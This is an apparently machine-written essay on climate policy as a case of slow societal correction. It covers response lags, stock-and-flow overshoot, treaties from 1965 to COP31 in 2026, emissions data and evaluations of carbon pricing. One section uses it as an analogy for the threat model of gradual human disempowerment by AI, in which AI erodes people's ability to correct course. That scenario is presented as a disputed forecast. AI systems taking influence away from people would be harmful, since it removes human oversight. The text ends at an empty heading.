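# Climate policy as a case of delayed correction, and what it implies for AI-driven disempowerment

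## What a corrective response is and why delay matters

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which builds up in the atmosphere and traps heat. Scientists were warning governments about CO2 in the 1960s, and states have negotiated climate treaties since the early 1990s. Yet annual fossil fuel emissions grew for most of that time, from about 9 billion tonnes in 1960 to a projected 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026, according to *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026), a summary of the yearly Global Carbon Budget by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The 2026 projection is 0.4% below the 2025 figure but still close to the record.

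Climate policy is therefore a well-documented case of societies correcting a harm late. Such cases are relevant to some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI), because they expect a harm from AI that would also arrive in small steps, with somebody profiting from each one, and they doubt that people would stop it in time.

A corrective response is an action that a society takes because people have noticed a harm or a warning of it, and that reduces the harm. The 5.7% fall in fossil emissions in 2020 doesn't qualify, because it came from the pandemic rather than from concern about the climate, and emissions then resumed their rise. The small fall in 2026 is a mixed case because it comes partly from solar and wind power and partly from an oil shock caused by the conflict in Iran. Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the Global Carbon Budget, makes the same distinction in Infobae's *Las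 emisiones de CO2 de combustibles fósiles caerán un 0,4% en 2026* (2026). He welcomes the fall but does not consider a reduction that comes partly from geopolitical crises a lasting solution.

### The chain from harm to effect

A harm is corrected in several steps, and each can take time. After the harm begins, it produces a signal that an observer could detect, and people recognise what the signal means. Someone with authority then decides to act, others carry out the decision, and eventually the harm shrinks.

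The history of PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls), oily chemicals that industry used mainly to cool electrical equipment, shows delay at each stage of the chain. *Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows 2004), the thirty-year update of a 1972 book, uses it as an example. Production began in 1929, and for forty years users dumped PCBs in landfills, sewers and open water. The signal came in 1966, more or less by luck, when the Danish researcher Soren Jensen was looking for the pesticide DDT and found PCBs everywhere as well. Recognition took further studies, which found the chemicals in almost every ecosystem and in human breast milk. Many countries decided on bans from the 1970s onward, but the bans did not deal with the PCBs already in old transformers and capacitors, and only some countries have laws under which firms bury or burn these safely. The effect is slow too, because a 1989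 estimate found that 30% of all the PCBs ever made were already in the environment, nearly all of them in soils, rivers and lakes, from which they would keep passing into living creatures for decades.

Other cases show that the links can fail in different ways. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common refrigerants, take 10 to 15 years to rise from the ground and begin damaging the ozone layer, so there is no signal of harm during that time. Recognition slows down when data are poor or when people explain them away with a wrong theory. Decisions slow down when many parties must agree, and *Limits to Growth* describes a delay of many years between the first observation of a problem and a common plan. Implementation is slow when it depends on changing machinery, because industrial plant lasts for decades and nobody can quickly turn an oil refinery into a tractor factory. Even after full implementation,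 the effect may come much later. The Netherlands banned a soil disinfectant in 1990, but a 1991 calculation projected that a contaminant from it would not peak in the groundwater until 2020.

The response lag is the time between a usable warning and a measurable reduction in what causes the harm. In climate policy, the lag ends when emissions fall. The harm may continue long afterwards, as it did with PCBs, so a short response lag does not guarantee a quick recovery.

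Economists who study recessions divide this period at the point where policy changes. Macmillan's *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, a chapter of a macroeconomics textbook, calls the time between a shock and the policy response the "inside lag", and the time between that response and its effect on the economy the "outside lag". Lumen Learning's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal & Monetary Policy* splits the inside lag into the months before statistics clearly show a downturn and the time lawmakers then need to settle on a response. Such divisions date back to at least 1972, when *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* quoted Milton Friedman on three types of lag, the first between the need for action and the recognition of that need.

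The distinction is useful because an institution can be quick to decide while its decisions are slow to take effect, or the reverse. A central bank can change its policy in less than a day, but firms plan their investments far ahead, so the economy responds only after about six months. A change in United States taxes needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president, and most of its delay comes before the decision. In climate policy, long delays before decisions have added to long delays after them.

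In economics, long lags are also an argument for doing less, but that argument does not apply well to CO2. A stimulus may take effect only after the recession is over, and then it adds to a boom. Macmillan compares the policymaker to the novice pilot of a large ship, who steers too hard because the ship turns long after the rudder does. With CO2, a government can back the wrong technology, but it is unlikely to cut emissions just as the problem is going away on its own, because the problem grows while governments deliberate.

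A few economic policies have no inside lag. In a recession, for example, people's income-tax bills fall along with their incomes, without a vote in parliament. Economists call these policies automatic stabilisers. Climate policy has had very few of them. Nothing in an ordinary market makes coal more expensive as CO2 accumulates in the air, so someone has to decide to raise its price.

### Stocks, flows and overshoot

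Delay does much more damage when a harm comes from a stock than when it comes from a flow. A stock is an accumulated amount, and a flow is what adds to it or drains it each year. CO2 in the air is a stock, while traffic noise behaves like a flow because it ends when the cars stop.

Suppose a tank holds 1,000 units of water. Each year 40 units flow in and 20 flow out, so the level rises by 20 a year and reaches 1,200 after ten years. If the inflow is then cut by a quarter, to 30, the level still rises by 10 a year and reaches 1,300 after another ten years. It stops rising only when the inflow is down to 20, half the original rate, and falls only when the inflow is lower still. With an inflow of 10, the tank takes thirty years to return from 1,300 to 1,000. The arithmetic is simple, but in experiments even well-educated people often get such problems wrong.

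The tank also shows what a lag costs. Suppose that harm sets in above 1,200, and that people read the gauge correctly at 1,100, well before the limit. They agree to halve the inflow, but need ten years to do it. With the inflow at 40 in the meantime, the level climbs by 200 and settles at 1,300. The excess over the limit is the net inflow per year times the lag, minus the room that was left when the warning came:

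20 × 10 − 100 = 100

A lag of five years would have kept the level at the limit. If the inflow is growing, as CO2 emissions were for decades, the same lag produces a larger excess.

The atmosphere's inflow and outflow of CO2 are in roughly the same proportion as this tank's. The Global Carbon Budget projects total CO2 emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes. Land and ocean have taken up 49% of emissions over the past decade, and the rest stays in the air. CSIRO reports a projected rise in CO2 concentration of 2.2 parts per million in 2026, to 427.7, which is 54% above the pre-industrial level. Uptake by land and ocean is less steady than the tank's outflow. Land uptake fell sharply during the 2023–24 El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, and then recovered. Climate change weakens both the land and ocean sinks.

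In one respect, the climate is harder to stabilize than the tank. Halving emissions might hold the concentration of CO2 steady for a time, but the temperature would still rise, because warming depends on cumulative emissions, the total CO2 that people have emitted. That total will stop growing only when people reach net zero, removing as much CO2 from the air as they emit.

Because warming depends on the total CO2 emitted, scientists can calculate a carbon budget, which is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit for a given chance of staying below a given temperature. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming, the remaining budget is 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the 2026 rate. The budget for 1.7°C is 510 billion tonnes, and for 2°C it is 1,035 billion. The budget therefore grows almost evenly, by a little under 180 billion tonnes for each further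 tenth of a degree. That is about four years of present emissions, so another decade at the present rate would add roughly a quarter of a degree. This estimate of the effect of delay is rough because the budgets also make an allowance for other greenhouse gases.

In climate policy, overshoot means exceeding 1.5°C and perhaps returning below it later. More generally, it means passing a limit because correction came late. *Limits to Growth* names three causes, which it calls "necessary and sufficient": growth or rapid change, a limit beyond which the system cannot safely go, and a delay or mistake in the responses that should keep the system within that limit. The book illustrates this with a driver approaching a red light. With a clear view and good brakes, the driver stops in time. The car may run the light if the windshield is fogged and a passenger has to call out where the light is, if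 the passenger lies, or if the brakes take two minutes to work.

Calling delay "sufficient" for overshoot is too strong, because people can allow for delay. In the same illustration, a driver who knows that the windshield has fogged up can slow down well before the junction. *Limits to Growth* itself elsewhere describes overshoot as inevitable only where there are no self-enforced limits. This matters for climate policy because governments had warnings long before they had much visible damage, and could have acted early.

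The outcome of an overshoot depends on whether the overloaded system can recover. New England several times built more sawmills than its forests could supply. Each time, the mills closed, the trees grew back over decades, and the building began again. Overgrazing can do permanent damage, because thinner grass exposes the soil to wind and rain, which carry it away, and the soil that remains supports even less grass. *Limits to Growth* calls the first pattern oscillation and the second collapse. It lists a significantly altered climate among the changes that would not reverse on any timescale meaningful to human society.

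The book's computer model of the world economy, World3, has drawn heavy criticism for underrating technology and the ability of markets to adapt. The criticism is persuasive for resources such as metals, whose prices rise as they run short, leading firms to look for more or use something else. It is less persuasive against the three-part account of overshoot, which does not depend on World3's scenarios, and least persuasive for CO2, because emitting it does not become more expensive unless governments put a price on it.

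### Why compare climate policy with AI

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, culture and states as AI replaces human participation step by step, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well in part because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this dependence would shrink as AI systems came to do the same work better or more cheaply. Firms, states and individuals following their ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this, even if no AI system sought power, and the loss could become irreversible. This is a forecast, and other researchers dispute it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues.

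Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice AI-driven disempowerment and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", and warn that the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". Climate policy offers some sixty years of evidence on how well those mechanisms work when nothing has subverted them. Climate harm built up slowly, many of the people who caused it profited, and stopping it required cooperation across borders. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the two problems for similar reasons. It argues that the real barriers to climate action are social, economic and political, since the technology exists and renewables are cheaper than fossil fuels, and it finds collective-action problems in AI too. But renewables have become cheap only recently, so the present state of the technology cannot show what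 held governments back in 1990.

The comparison has limits. CO2 is known to accumulate in the atmosphere, but nobody has shown that influence lost to AI would build up in the same way. Climate change has also left parliaments and voters with most of their power to respond, but gradual disempowerment would by definition weaken that power.

How much AI policy can learn from the climate case depends on what caused the delay. In *A Synopsis* of their book, Meadows, Randers and Meadows attribute delays to inattention, faulty data, false theories, deliberate efforts to mislead, and momentum. Their list omits governments that understand the problem but wait for others to pay, and governments that find the remedy too expensive. There are four main explanations for the delay in climate policy. The first is that people and governments did not grasp the problem, or its urgency, early enough. The second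 is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' efforts while contributing less than one's share. Every state gained from cuts made elsewhere and paid for its own, so each waited for the rest. The third is that incumbents, meaning the firms, workers, regions and states whose income or power depends on the present arrangement, used that power to block action. The fourth is that until recently the alternatives to fossil fuels were so expensive that even a well-informed government with no opposition would have moved slowly.

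All four explanations can be partly true, but they differ in what would have shortened the lag. If the obstacle was recognition, clearer science and better public understanding would have helped. If it was free-riding, a treaty with penalties would have helped. If it was incumbents, the remedy would have been to compensate them or defeat them politically, and if it was high costs, to spend earlier on solar panels, wind turbines and batteries.

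## From first warnings to treaties and emissions cuts, 1965–2026

Several warnings about CO2 could mark the start of the response lag. Scientists told the United States government in 1965 that CO2 might change the climate, estimated the warming in 1979 and called for a cut in emissions in 1988. States agreed on the first binding limits in 1997, which covered only industrial countries.

### Warnings from 1965 to 1988

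In November 1965 the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised Lyndon Johnson, published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. Most of it deals with ordinary pollution, but an appendix covers CO2. The oceanographer Roger Revelle led the group that wrote the appendix, which included Charles Keeling, whose measurements in Hawaii had shown since 1958 that CO2 in the air was rising. The committee expected about 25% more CO2 in the air by 2000 and thought this could change the climate markedly. The actual increase was nearer 15%, but the committee was right about the cause and direction.

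The 1965 committee could not say how serious the change would be. The appendix estimated that a 25% increase in CO2 could cause anywhere from 0.6°C to 4°C of warming. As a remedy, the committee discussed making the Earth reflect more sunlight, for instance by scattering bright particles over the oceans, and it wanted more research into such methods. It did not propose burning less fossil fuel, so a government that followed its advice would have funded research without cutting emissions.

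In 1979 the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the climate models behind such warnings were sound. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and eight colleagues met for several days that July. Their study, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, became known as the Charney report. The panel compared models from two groups, led by Syukuro Manabe in Princeton and James Hansen at NASA. If CO2 doubled and the climate had time to adjust fully, Manabe's models projected about 2°C of warming and Hansen's about 4°C. The panel then looked for processes the models had left out or handled badly, such as changes in clouds, and found none that would make the warming negligible. It widened the range by half a degree at each end to allow for uncertainty, giving an estimate of 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

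Four decades of research narrowed the range around that estimate but hardly changed the estimate itself. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C.

In the foreword to the Charney report, Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's Climate Research Board, explained that the oceans absorb heat and could delay visible warming for decades. "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late," he wrote. But the panel had been asked about the science, and it recommended no emissions target.

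In June 1988, Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the warming of recent decades was a real trend and not a chance variation. He said the greenhouse effect very probably explained it. A few days later, more than 300 scientists and officials met in Toronto for a conference on the changing atmosphere. They called on governments and industry to cut CO2 emissions by about 20% from the 1988 level by 2005.

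The Toronto proposal set a numerical emissions target for 2005 but bound no government. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), a table of yearly emissions since 1850, puts fossil emissions at 21.9 billion tonnes of CO2 in 1988 and 29.6 billion in 2005, an increase of 35%. Based on the 1988 figure, the target was about 17.5 billion.

### Treaties from 1992 to 2015

States adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and most of them signed it in Rio de Janeiro that June or soon afterwards. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" interference with the climate, but it does not define that level. Article 4 set industrial countries the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the wording was too loose to make this binding. The firmer duties were to report emissions and to run a national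 programme of climate measures. Under Article 3, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage, so a government that had signed could hardly use uncertainty to justify delay without going back on what it had agreed.

The industrial countries as a group met the aim for 2000, mainly because industry in Russia and eastern Europe collapsed after 1990. Emissions in the United States rose, and world fossil emissions rose by 12% over the decade.

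In Kyoto in December 1997, industrial countries accepted binding limits on their emissions for the first time. Together they agreed to cut emissions to at least 5% below the 1990 level, on average, from 2008 to 2012. The target was 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan. A country could meet part of its target by buying permits from another country or by paying for cuts in the developing world. Developing countries had no limits.

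The protocol could not take effect until 55 states had ratified it, including industrial countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 CO2 emissions. The United States signed but never ratified, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Without the United States, the protocol needed Russia to reach the 55% threshold. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Canada ratified but left in 2012, when its emissions were far above its target. When countries can stay out of a treaty or leave it, they have an incentive to rely on others' emissions cuts instead of making their own.

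All 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied with it, nine of them only by acquiring permits or credits from elsewhere (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016, *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*). The former communist countries complied easily because their emissions had fallen far below the 1990 level before the protocol existed. But world fossil emissions were 54% higher in 2012 than in 1990. Full compliance with a treaty is weak evidence of a corrective response if the treaty requires little of its members and leaves out the countries where emissions are growing fastest.

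Governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen in December 2009. In the last hours of the conference, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord. Several countries objected, and the conference "took note" of the text instead of adopting it. The Copenhagen Accord recognised the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and invited countries to submit whatever cuts they were willing to make. It had no legal force, but it began a shift from negotiating each country's target to letting each country choose its own.

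The Paris Agreement of December 2015 made that method permanent. Its members aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each must submit a new national pledge every five years and report on its progress. These procedural duties are binding, but each country chooses the size of its pledge and faces no penalty under the agreement for missing it. In return for this weakness, the agreement obtained pledges from nearly every state, including China and India, which Kyoto had never done.

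### The US withdrawal and COP31

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump announced a withdrawal in 2017, but the agreement did not let members give notice until three years after it entered into force, and a withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The country was therefore out only from November 2020 until February 2021, when Joe Biden brought it back. The three-year wait did not apply the second time, so Trump gave notice in January 2025 and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

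The members of the 1992 convention meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The thirty-first, in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without an overarching agreement. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, the Turkish and Australian organisers had proposed two general decisions, called the Antalya Pact. Countries disagreed mainly over whether the pact should repeat a commitment from COP28 in Dubai to move away from fossil fuels. The last draft acknowledged that temperatures would overshoot 1.5°C, but it did not mention fossil fuels and it kept references to carbon capture, which opponents saw as an excuse for continued production. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, and the pact failed because such decisions require consensus.

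The participants disagree about who was to blame. Sources in the conference presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the European Union then raised objections about trade. The European Union said it objected because the final text failed to acknowledge fossil fuels' role in climate change and weakened earlier commitments. The wording of the last draft at least partly supports the European account, though it does not rule out a dispute about trade as well.

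Delegates did agree on 36 agenda items. They arranged for the Kyoto-era Adaptation Fund to serve only the Paris Agreement, and they set rules for a work programme on finance in 2027 and 2028. They also adopted guidance on international carbon markets and extended a programme for workers and communities affected by the move away from fossil fuels. But they did not agree to extend the Mitigation Work Programme, the forum in which countries discuss how to cut emissions faster. The pact's failure did not cause any country's pledge to lapse. Countries can still agree on many practical matters through this process, even though they cannot agree to name the main cause of the harm in a joint text.

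The table gives the main intervals as differences between calendar years.

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| US science panel, 1965 | Climate convention, 1992 | 27 |
| Charney report, 1979 | Climate convention, 1992 | 13 |
| Toronto target, 1988 | First binding limits agreed, Kyoto 1997 | 9 |
| Kyoto Protocol agreed, 1997 | Kyoto Protocol in force, 2005 | 8 |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Paris Agreement, with pledges from nearly all states, 2015 | 23 |
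| Toronto target, 1988 | Peak of emissions in developed countries, about 2005 | 17 |
| US science panel, 1965 | Lasting fall in world fossil emissions | More than 61 |
| Toronto target, 1988 | Lasting fall in world fossil emissions | More than 38 |

The Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025) places the emissions peak for developed countries, taken as members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), at around 2005. Their fossil emissions fell by about 1.5% a year between 2015 and 2024. For this group, the response lag ended after 17 years if the usable warning came in 1988, or after 40 if it came in 1965. For the world as a whole, the lag has lasted 38 years so far, even counting from 1988.

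### What happened to emissions

World fossil emissions were 11.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 1965, 22.7 billion in 1990 and 35.4 billion in 2015, according to Open Climate Data. For 2025, Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives 38.4 billion, a record. The 2025 figure subtracts the CO2 that cement slowly reabsorbs, so it is not strictly comparable with the others, but the difference is small beside the rise. Adding up the yearly figures in the table shows that about four-fifths of the fossil CO2 emitted between 1850 and 2024 came after the first warnings in 1965, and 54% came after 1992, the year of the convention.

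Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions are projected to fall by 0.4% in 2026, which would be the first fall since 2020. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), by Zeke Hausfather and Pierre Friedlingstein, gives a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so a fall is not certain. Most of the projected decline comes from oil, which falls by 1.9% after the Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz. Gas falls by 0.3%, while coal, the dirtiest of the three, rises by 0.6%.

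Single-year falls have misled people before. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) lists small declines in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, each after an economic or political shock, and each time emissions later rose again. Emissions were also level between 2014 and 2016, without any such shock, before the rise resumed. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026) reports that Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist on the project, told a briefing she expects another rebound "when the oil tensions go away". The 2026 fall also has a more lasting component, since growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Without the oil shock, though, emissions would probably still have risen slightly.

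India's emissions are projected to rise by 4.4% in 2026, while China's fall by 0.9% and the European Union's by 1.5%. For the United States, the Global Carbon Project's own announcement, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), projects a decrease of 1.3%, mainly from coal. CSIRO gives an increase of 1.3% but attributes it to lower coal emissions, so its wording is an error. The fall follows a rise in US coal use in 2025, caused by high gas prices and cold weather.

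Total CO2 emissions, including land use, are still rising, from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to a record 43.3 billion in 2026. The whole increase comes from land, where an El Niño has dried out Southeast Asia and worsened peat fires. Carbon Brief calculates that the total would have fallen to about 42.6 billion if land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level. Estimates for land are much less certain than those for fossil fuels, so neither the record nor the calculated decline deserves much weight.

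The ten-year averages are more informative. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year from 2016 to 2025, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Growth in fossil emissions alone peaked at around 3% a year in the 2000s and slowed to 0.8% a year in the decade to 2024. The Global Carbon Project attributes the slowdown to climate policies, technology, renewables and a shift from coal to gas. It also attributes the peak in growth to China's rapid expansion. No country can sustain that kind of industrial boom indefinitely, so growth would have slowed somewhat even without climate policy.

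According to CSIRO, 40 economies cut their emissions significantly while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. These 40 account for 26% of world fossil emissions. This is good evidence that growth does not require rising emissions, at least in countries that are already rich. But the usual national figures count CO2 in the country where it is emitted, so a country can also lower its total by importing steel that it used to make.

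### What climate policy achieved

To measure the effect of a climate policy, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it (the counterfactual). Emissions may fall after a law comes into force because of a recession or a mild winter rather than the law, and a policy may have worked even in a country where emissions rose, if they would otherwise have risen more. The studies below differ mostly in how they estimate the counterfactual.

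Comparing countries with and without binding Kyoto Protocol targets can be misleading, because countries willing to accept a target may have been cleaner anyway. To address this, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto commitments. Membership indicates a willingness to join international agreements but presumably has no direct effect on emissions. In their sample of 40 countries between 1995 and 2007, Kyoto commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7%. The countries' carbon footprints, which include the CO2 from making the goods they import, did not fall. On this evidence, Kyoto moved emissions abroad and did little or nothing to reduce the world total.

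Other economists have compared a country that had a target with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of countries without targets. They choose the weights so that the mixture closely matches the country's emissions before the treaty, and treat any later gap as the treaty's effect. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, found very little evidence of a reduction by this method. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, used a related method and found that emissions in the participating industrial countries were about 7% lower than they would have been without the treaty. Results this different suggest that the comparison group is the weak point, because nearly every industrial country had a target and few suitable countries remain to compare them with. Kyoto probably reduced emissions somewhat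 in member countries, but its effect on the world total was small and may have been zero.

Evidence on the European Union's carbon market is better, because the market covers some firms in a country and not others. Since 2005, large power plants and factories have had to hand in a permit for every tonne of CO2 they emit, and the Union limits the number of permits. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices*, used sectors outside the market to estimate what emissions in the covered sectors would have been without it. They found that the market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the Union's total emissions, even though permits were cheap. They suggest that firms expected the rules to become stricter and invested accordingly.

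In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025) matched French manufacturers in the carbon market with similar manufacturers outside it, and found that the regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% to 16%. The firms did not shrink, and the researchers found no sign that they had moved polluting production elsewhere. That last result seems to conflict with the finding that Kyoto shifted emissions abroad, but both could be right, since permits were cheap and many factories received them free, which gave firms little reason to move.

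A single study may have hit on an unusual case, so reviews of many studies are stronger evidence. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Ex-Post Evaluations on the Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) covers 80 evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes. Each evaluation estimated what emissions would have been without the carbon price, usually by comparison with regions, sectors or firms that did not pay it. At least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, by between 5% and 21%. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this lowered the range to between 4% and 15%.

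In *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) worked backwards from emissions to policies. They searched the emissions of 41 countries between 1998 and 2022 for sudden drops that economic growth, population and similar factors could not explain, then checked which policies had come into force at about the same time. Their counterfactual is the path a sector's emissions would have followed without the break. Among some 1,500 policies, they found 63 cases of a large reduction, together worth between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2. Most of the successes combined measures, such as a carbon price with regulation or subsidies.

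Some of the other policies may also have worked, because the method detects only large, abrupt drops. It would miss the effect of a building code that improves houses over thirty years. Timing is also imperfect evidence that a policy caused a drop. Still, even the upper estimate is less than 5% of one year's global fossil emissions, a modest amount for two decades of policy in most of the large economies.

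The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) found similar averages when it reviewed more than 220 evaluations for its *Emissions Gap Report 2026*. The Mail & Guardian (2026) reports that policies for the electricity sector lowered emissions by 9% on average compared with no policy. Carbon taxes and permit markets lowered them by 5% to 13%.

All these methods mismeasure policies that change emissions in other countries. When subsidies in one country make solar panels cheaper everywhere, emissions also fall in the comparison countries, so the methods underestimate the subsidies' effect. They overestimate a regulation's effect when factories move to an unregulated country and raise emissions there. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the net error. The underestimate may well be larger in the long run, and if so, studies of single policies underrate what governments have achieved together.

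Even so, the measured effects are far too small to stop total emissions from growing. Suppose a policy cuts emissions by 10% compared with no policy, in an economy where they would otherwise grow by 2% a year. After a little over five years, emissions return to their original level. They would have been about a tenth higher without the policy, but the national total alone would not show this. Carbon prices also apply to little more than a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank, so a reduction of 5% to 13% where they apply lowers the world total by only about 1% to 3%.

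### Failure or slow success

The 2026 warming projections can support either an optimistic or a pessimistic view of this record. UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if present policies continue, 2.6°C if countries also carry out their pledges in full and then make similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they meet their additional net-zero targets as well.

People who regard climate policy as a failure compare these figures with the agreed goals, and emissions with zero. *New figures confirm* (2025), from the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO, noted that fossil emissions were 10% higher in 2025 than in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement. CICERO researcher Glen Peters called the rise "relentless". UNEP itself blames "decades of insufficient mitigation action" for making a larger overshoot of 1.5°C unavoidable, the Mail & Guardian reports. To keep that overshoot as small as still seems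 possible, greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030, but full implementation of the pledges would cut them by 5% to 8%.

Others think the right comparison is with the world's earlier course. Mongabay cites an analysis by the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, which found that the world was heading for 4°C of warming by 2100 before the Paris Agreement, and that by 2025 the projection had fallen to 2.6°C. CO2 emissions grew by about 18.4% in the decade before Paris and by 1.2% in the decade after it. UNEP found that renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as its 2015 scenarios projected, and solar capacity seven times as fast.

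The figures of 10% and 1.2% for emissions growth since Paris measure different things. Fossil emissions alone rose by 10%. The smaller figure fits the total including land use, where emissions from deforestation and similar causes fell over the same period and cancelled most of the increase. The slow-success reading therefore depends a good deal on the fall in land-use emissions. That fall helps the climate, but it is not evidence that the world has begun to give up fossil fuels, and a year of peat fires can undo part of it.

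The fall from 4°C should also be treated with caution, because the starting point was a forecast. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading*, argued that researchers had too often treated an extreme scenario, in which coal use expands hugely, as the likely result of doing nothing. To the extent that forecasts before Paris shared that assumption, some of the apparent progress is a correction of the forecast. Cheaper renewables and slower growth in China account for more of it, and policy is only partly responsible for either. UNEP did credit the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering the projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). But UNEP is part of the process it is judging, and no one can observe what would have happened without the agreement.

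Small changes in the projections from one year to the next are weak evidence about policy. Projected warming if pledges are fully implemented was 2.6°C to 2.8°C in 2024, then 2.3°C to 2.5°C in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and 2.6°C again in 2026. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, attributes about 0.1°C of the 2025 improvement to changes in method. Daily Sabah reported that Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 edition, attributed the worse outlook to the American withdrawal and to an upward revision of past emissions. Yet the gap between what countries promise and what their policies would deliver narrowed, largely because UNEP no longer counts the American promise.

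On balance, the slow-success reading is right that a corrective response is under way. Projected warming has fallen by more than a degree, which is too much to put down to forecasting errors alone, and policies have measurably reduced emissions in many places. But the failure reading is right about the result so far. World fossil emissions have yet to begin a lasting fall and in 2026 are still about two-thirds higher than in 1990, so the response lag is not over.

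Further falls in the projections depend heavily on promises that governments have not yet backed with policy. UNEP expects only six members of the G20 group of large economies to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under present policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. India's target, however, limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, and UNEP projects that India will meet it while its total emissions continue to rise.

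## How much warming is fixed before action takes effect

Some of the delay between climate action and its results is physical, and no government could have shortened it. Estimates of this delay differ widely, largely because people use "committed warming" for three different things. The constant-concentration commitment is the warming that would follow if atmospheric CO2 stayed at its present level. The zero-emissions commitment is the further change in global temperature after net CO2 emissions reach zero. The third is the warming from committed emissions, which are the CO2 that existing power plants, factories and vehicles will emit if they run for their normal lifetimes.

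### Warming at constant concentrations

Extra CO2 makes the Earth take in more energy than it radiates to space. The surface warms until the two balance again, but this takes a long time because most of the heat goes into the ocean, which takes centuries to warm through. *Dangerous human-made interference with climate*, a study by James Hansen's group, reports that in a climate model with a fixed increase in greenhouse gases, the surface reached half of its eventual warming within 25 years and three-quarters after 150 years. The last quarter took several more centuries.

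Scientists measure the warming influence of greenhouse gases, called forcing, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. In *Young People's Burden* (2016), Hansen's group put the total human-made forcing at 2.5 watts and assumed that each watt eventually causes 0.75°C of warming, in line with the Charney report's central estimate. The 1.15°C of warming up to that time had therefore "used up" about 1.55 watts, and the remaining forcing would cause roughly another 0.7°C:

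(2.5 − 1.55) × 0.75 ≈ 0.7

*Target atmospheric CO2* (2008), an earlier paper from the group, gave a similar figure of 0.6°C, plus 1.4°C more if ice sheets and vegetation also had time to adjust.

The warming expected if concentrations stay constant is not inevitable, because they stay constant only if people keep emitting enough to replace what land and ocean absorb, which is about half of present emissions. Most of this warming would therefore come from future emissions. The constant-concentration scenario featured prominently in the IPCC's 2007 report, and many readers wrongly concluded that past emissions alone had made decades of further warming unavoidable.

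### Why warming nearly stops at net zero

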